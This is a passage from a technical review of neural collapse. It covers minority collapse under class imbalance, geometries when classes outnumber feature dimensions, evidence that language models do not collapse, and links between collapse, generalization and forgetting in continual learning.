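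The slowness of the movement largely reconciles these results with those of Zhao and colleagues. In a simulation with free features, all the metrics of Ji and colleagues fell roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving a metric requires squaring the number of steps. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, or about 78,000 steps, halving it again would take some six billion steps, or 16 million passes. By the same rule, extending a run on FashionMNIST from 200 to 2,000 passes should lower the metrics by about 17 per cent, which fits the slight decrease that Zhao and colleagues saw with λ = 0.

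The two papers still differ on NC0. Zhao and colleagues treat its convergence to zero as necessary for collapse. Without decay, SGD never changes the sum of the rows, so the raw NC0 does not go to zero. This need not rule out collapse under cross-entropy, because the classifier keeps growing and NC3 compares matrices after scaling them to unit size. The constant sum becomes an ever smaller share of the classifier, so the scaled NC0 can still go to zero. Under sign descent with decoupled decay, the scaled NC0 does not go to zero, because the sum of the rows grows in proportion to the classifier and its share stays at 64 per cent with ten classes.

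## Tests outside balanced image classification

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image datasets with the same number of images in each class, one correct label per image and more features than classes. The stationarity equation holds without these conditions, so it can help show what changes when they are not met.

### Unequal classes

The average of δhᵀ gives every image the same weight, so a class counts in proportion to its size. If class c has n_c of the N training images, and its features and errors have collapsed, the equation becomes

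W = −(1/λ) Σ_c (n_c/N) δ̄_c h̄_cᵀ.

Take two equally rare classes a and b, with n images each, and suppose that the network treats them alike. It gives their images probability p on the correct class and r on the other rare class. If we subtract one classifier row from the other, the terms from all other classes cancel, which leaves

w_a − w_b = (n/λN) · (1 − p + r) · (h̄_a − h̄_b).

The factor 1 − p + r is below one as long as the network gives the correct class the highest probability. With ten classes of 5,000 images and λ = 0.0005, n/λN is 200. If three of the classes have only five images each, n/λN falls to 0.29 for those three. The weight rows of two rare classes can then differ only slightly unless their class means are far apart.

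In the unconstrained feature model the class means depend on the rows in the same way, because h̄_a − h̄_b equals (1 − p + r)/(λ_H N) times w_a − w_b. Substituting one equation into the other leaves two possibilities. Either the rows are identical, or

(1 − p + r)² = N²λ_Wλ_H/n.

Once n falls to N²λ_Wλ_H, the second option would need a factor of one or more, so the rows and the class means merge.

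Fang, He and colleagues (2021) discovered this effect and named it minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. Their model limits the size of the weights and features instead of penalizing it. When they solved it numerically, the rows for the rare classes moved closer together as the imbalance ratio R (the size of a common class divided by that of a rare one) increased, and became identical at a finite R. Their proof covers only the limit of infinite R.

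They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 with the 2020 recipe, keeping three, five or seven classes at full size and shrinking the others. The rare rows became parallel once R was large enough. In a VGG13 with seven common classes, this happened at a smaller R with λ = 0.005 than with λ = 0.0005. The model predicted the threshold well, although it used weight and feature sizes measured in the trained networks. ResNet-18 needed extreme ratios. With seven common classes on CIFAR10, its rare rows became parallel at R = 5,000, which leaves one image per rare class.

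Merged rows give all rare classes the same probability, so the network can't fit its training set and never reaches the terminal phase in which neural collapse normally appears.

### The geometry before rare classes merge

Below that point, unequal classes still distort the simplex frame. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) derives the geometry that replaces it under cross-entropy with vanishing weight decay. The best logits are the same as for balanced classes, (C − 1)/C for the correct class and −1/C for the others, but the table of logits has one column per image, so common classes fill more of it.

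Suppose half the classes have Rn images each and the other half n. The singular values of the table are then √(Rn) for directions that separate common classes, √n for those that separate rare classes, and √((R + 1)n/2) for the one that separates the two groups. The smallest total penalty still splits each singular value equally between W and the features, so W also gives less room to the differences between rare classes. Their formulas give these values for ten classes, five of them rare:

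| R | Length of common rows ÷ rare rows | Length of common means ÷ rare means | Cosine between common rows | Cosine between rare rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.34 | −0.15 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.67 |

Common classes have longer rows but shorter feature vectors, because the penalty includes each class's row once but a feature vector for every image. Rows and class means therefore no longer line up, so NC3 fails along with NC2. The features of each class still gather at a single point.

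No positive λ produces this arrangement exactly. It gives every image the same margin and therefore errors of the same size, so the average of δzᵀ would have eigenvalues in the ratio R to 1 for common and rare classes. But the stationarity equation makes that average proportional to WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues are in the ratio √R to 1. With positive weight decay, rare classes must therefore keep larger errors. By the formula for two rare classes, a class with a hundredth of the images has a value of 1 − p + r ten times as large.

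To test the predicted geometry, Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 for 350 epochs on subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 with R between 1 and 100. The networks came closer to the predicted geometry than to the simplex frame. They approached the predicted geometry more slowly at R = 100, and the classifier matched it better than the features did.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues argue that minority collapse needs strong regularization, while Fang and colleagues write that a small λ does not remove the problem. Both claims are compatible with the threshold N²λ_Wλ_H, because a small enough λ keeps the rare classes apart for a fixed dataset, but at a fixed λ, adding images to the common classes raises N until the rare ones merge. The threshold is hard to apply to real networks, because ordinary training has no λ_H. With N = 35,000 and λ_W = 0.0005, merging begins at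 one image per class if λ_H is 0.0000016 and at 306 if it is 0.0005.

Dang and colleagues prove that under squared error, by contrast, the rows of a model without a bias stay perpendicular whatever the class sizes, with squared lengths √(n_cλ_H/λ_W) − Nλ_H. A row's length reaches zero at the same threshold, n_c = N²λ_Wλ_H, so the rows of rare classes vanish one by one instead of merging with each other. In a six-layer ReLU network followed by linear layers, trained for 12,000 passes on CIFAR10 classes of 100 to 500 images, the distances from this geometry ended at 0.05 or less.

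Fang and colleagues tested the explanation directly by repeating the images of rare classes during training, which increases those classes' share of the average. At R = 1,000, more repetition widened the angles between the rare rows, as predicted. On FashionMNIST with five common classes, test accuracy on the rare classes rose from 20 to 57 per cent for VGG11 and from 34 to 53 per cent for ResNet-18. These figures overstate the benefit, because they come from whichever of four repetition rates, including no repetition, had the best test accuracy. The best rate was never 1,000, at which all classes count equally. Restoring the symmetry of the rows therefore doesn't guarantee that the network learns the rare classes well. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) supports this by proving that, in a simplified model, classes with too few images do better on new data if their features keep some spread.

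### More classes than feature dimensions

A simplex frame of C vectors needs C − 1 dimensions. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves a generalized form of neural collapse for narrower layers. It analyses gradient descent on free features with cross-entropy and suitably chosen penalties. The features still collapse to their class means and align with the classifier. As the penalties vanish, the classifier's rows approach vectors of equal length whose largest pairwise cosine is as small as possible.

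In a plane, this is the same even spacing around a circle that very deep stacks favour, so four classes form a square. With d dimensions and between d + 2 and 2d classes, the smallest possible maximum cosine is zero, which can be achieved by placing vectors in opposite directions along the axes. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet fit into 512 features this way, with no two rows less than 90 degrees apart, while the simplex frame would put them 90.06 degrees apart. With more than 2d classes, some rows must be less than 90 degrees apart. Gao and colleagues call the arrangement a Grassmannian frame, but the usual definition of that term minimizes the largest absolute value of the cosine. For four vectors in a plane, that definition would allow neighbours 45 degrees apart, a poor arrangement for a classifier.

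Dang and colleagues find that squared error again leaves out whole classes when there are fewer feature dimensions than classes and the classes are unequal in size. The smallest classes get zero weight rows and zero features.

When there are more classes than units, collapse also no longer implies that W has low rank, because the sum of one outer product per class can have full rank.

### Language models

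A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. If each token is a class, there are tens of thousands of classes, far more than the number of feature dimensions, and their frequencies are very unequal. The labels are also ambiguous, because many different tokens can follow the same text.

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) was an early search for neural collapse in this setting. It used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a manageable stand-in for larger text collections. Word frequencies in TinyStories resemble those of human language, so the classes are realistically unequal in size, but the content is much narrower.

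Larger models now provide clear evidence against NC1. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every token that occurred at least 50 times as the next token in a collection of Wikipedia text, Abrahao computed the mean and variance of the features from which the models predicted it. Variation within a token made up 79 to 91 per cent of the total in 13 models and 69 per cent in GPT-2 XL, whose class means nearly lie on a line.

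On the simpler NC1 ratio, the 13 models scored between about 4 and 11, while researchers usually require less than 0.1 to call an image classifier collapsed. Larger models were no closer to collapse. The share was 83 per cent in the smallest Pythia model and 89 per cent in the largest. The result hardly changed when the analysis used more than 24,000 tokens instead of about 500, or when it used text from the Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained.

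Abrahao also identifies a flaw in some earlier evidence for simplex frames, including Abrahao's own. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(C − 1) whether or not they form a simplex frame. For example, if four vectors form two opposite pairs at right angles, each has cosines of −1, 0 and 0 with the other three. The average is −1/3, the same as for a perfect frame of four. The 2020 study of neural collapse avoided this problem because it measured how much the individual cosines vary.

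Abrahao's explanation for the missing collapse is that the features must store context. The model chooses between two tokens a and b using the difference of their logits, (w_a − w_b)·h, so if the choice depends on the context, h has to vary along w_a − w_b. Abrahao proves that the features' variance in this direction is at least 16·q̄(1 − q̄)·I/‖w_a − w_b‖², where q̄ is the average probability of a in a choice between the two, and I is the information that the context gives about the choice. In all 286 pairs of tokens tested, the variance exceeded this minimum, with a median ratio of 21.

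However, this theorem doesn't rule out collapse within each token, because two tight clusters, one for a and one for b, would satisfy it. Ambiguity rules out such clusters. If one context makes a token 90 per cent likely and another makes it 30 per cent likely, the two contexts need different logits and therefore different features, even when the same token follows both. Abrahao's measurements support only part of the explanation. The means of related tokens were further apart where context carried more information about the choice among them, but the much larger variation within tokens showed no such relation.

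Weight decay still has a visible effect on the classifier. If a group of related tokens shares an average row, decay penalizes that row once per token in the group, however often the tokens occur. Abrahao's theory therefore predicts shorter average rows for groups with more distinct tokens, and this held in all 24 comparisons.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested whether collapse would return without the ambiguity by training small transformers on artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct next token. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs names a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes. The label is the combination of colour and shape, which gives eight labels.

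After 30 passes over the data, inputs with the same colour or the same shape had similar features, although nothing in the labels marks "red circle" and "red square" as related. By 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the features had moved towards equal spacing by label, especially in larger models. In Abrahao's measurements of the Pythia models during pretraining, the structure of related tokens also peaked early and declined, but it partly recovered in four of the six sizes. This difference fits the idea that ambiguity prevents collapse, but the two settings also differ in scale, number of classes and number of passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

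### Whether collapse helps a trained network

In the 2020 study, test accuracy mostly rose while the features collapsed, but both changed with training time, so the study doesn't show whether one caused the other. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, cite Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran's 2022 observation that features collapse more strongly when the training set is small, and find the same in their own networks. Since training on fewer examples generally makes a network worse on new data, stronger collapse doesn't always come with better test accuracy. The gap that Han and colleagues measured between training and test images also supports this conclusion.

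Networks with the same geometry can also perform very differently on test data. Gao and colleagues compared networks that had learned the same geometry, but rotated or with the classes in different positions. The networks fitted the training set equally well but differed greatly on new images. Because the study varied the placement of the classes directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Gao and colleagues prove a theorem about the effect of permuting the classes, but they don't explain the effect of rotation.

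Complete collapse removes information that a new task may need. If all images of dogs have the same penultimate features, no classifier using those features can tell breeds apart. This information may survive in earlier layers. In the experiments with artificial languages, similarity by colour and shape could remain visible there after the last layer's features were grouped by label.

Collapse may be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as an image from a class the network never saw. Ammar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the features of unfamiliar inputs become perpendicular to the C − 1 directions spanned by the centred class means. They used the share of a feature vector that lies along those directions as a detection score. Lanzillotta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which regularizing the size of the features sped up collapse and separated familiar from unfamiliar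 inputs more clearly. This regularization changes the features in several ways at once, so the clearer separation may not come from collapse.

### Learning one task after another

Lanzillotta and colleagues apply the same idea to forgetting in continual learning, where a network trains on a sequence of tasks and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes a small store of old examples into the new training data. The researchers split CIFAR100, Tiny-ImageNet and the bird dataset CUB200 into ten tasks each and trained ResNets and vision transformers with stores of different sizes. After each task they measured the network's accuracy on the old tasks and the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on its frozen features.

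A small replay buffer of old data was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features. The network's own classifier needed a far larger buffer to separate them, and the gap between the features and the classifier closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks kept their old classes separable with very little replay.

Without replay, old classes behave like unfamiliar inputs. Their features soon lost the part along the current class means. The theory predicts that weight decay multiplies the rest by 1 − ηλ at each step. At the CIFAR100 settings, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it would halve in about 69,000 steps. Weight decay also limits the growth of the current class means, which otherwise masks the old signal, so stronger decay can speed up forgetting or slow it.

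When all tasks share one classifier, classes from earlier tasks become rare and are at risk of minority collapse. Batches that represent all tasks equally prevented this, for the same reason that repeating rare images does. A separate classifier for each task avoids the problem even without replay, but the errors then sum to zero within each task, which removes one dimension per task. With ten tasks of ten classes, the centred class means have rank at most 90, compared with 99 for a single classifier.

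The researchers attribute the failure of the network's own classifier to collapse of the stored examples, which gather tightly around their own means while the other old images remain spread out. Many decision boundaries then fit the stored examples perfectly, and training need not find one that also works for the rest. To check this, they built classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet directly from class means and covariances. Replacing the true means with those of the stored examples lowered accuracy, and also using the stored examples' covariance lowered it below the original network's. This shows that the distorted statistics are enough to cause the loss, but not that collapse produced the distortion, since any small sample gives a poor estimate of a covariance. Training with the same store while preventing its examples from collapsing would distinguish the two explanations.
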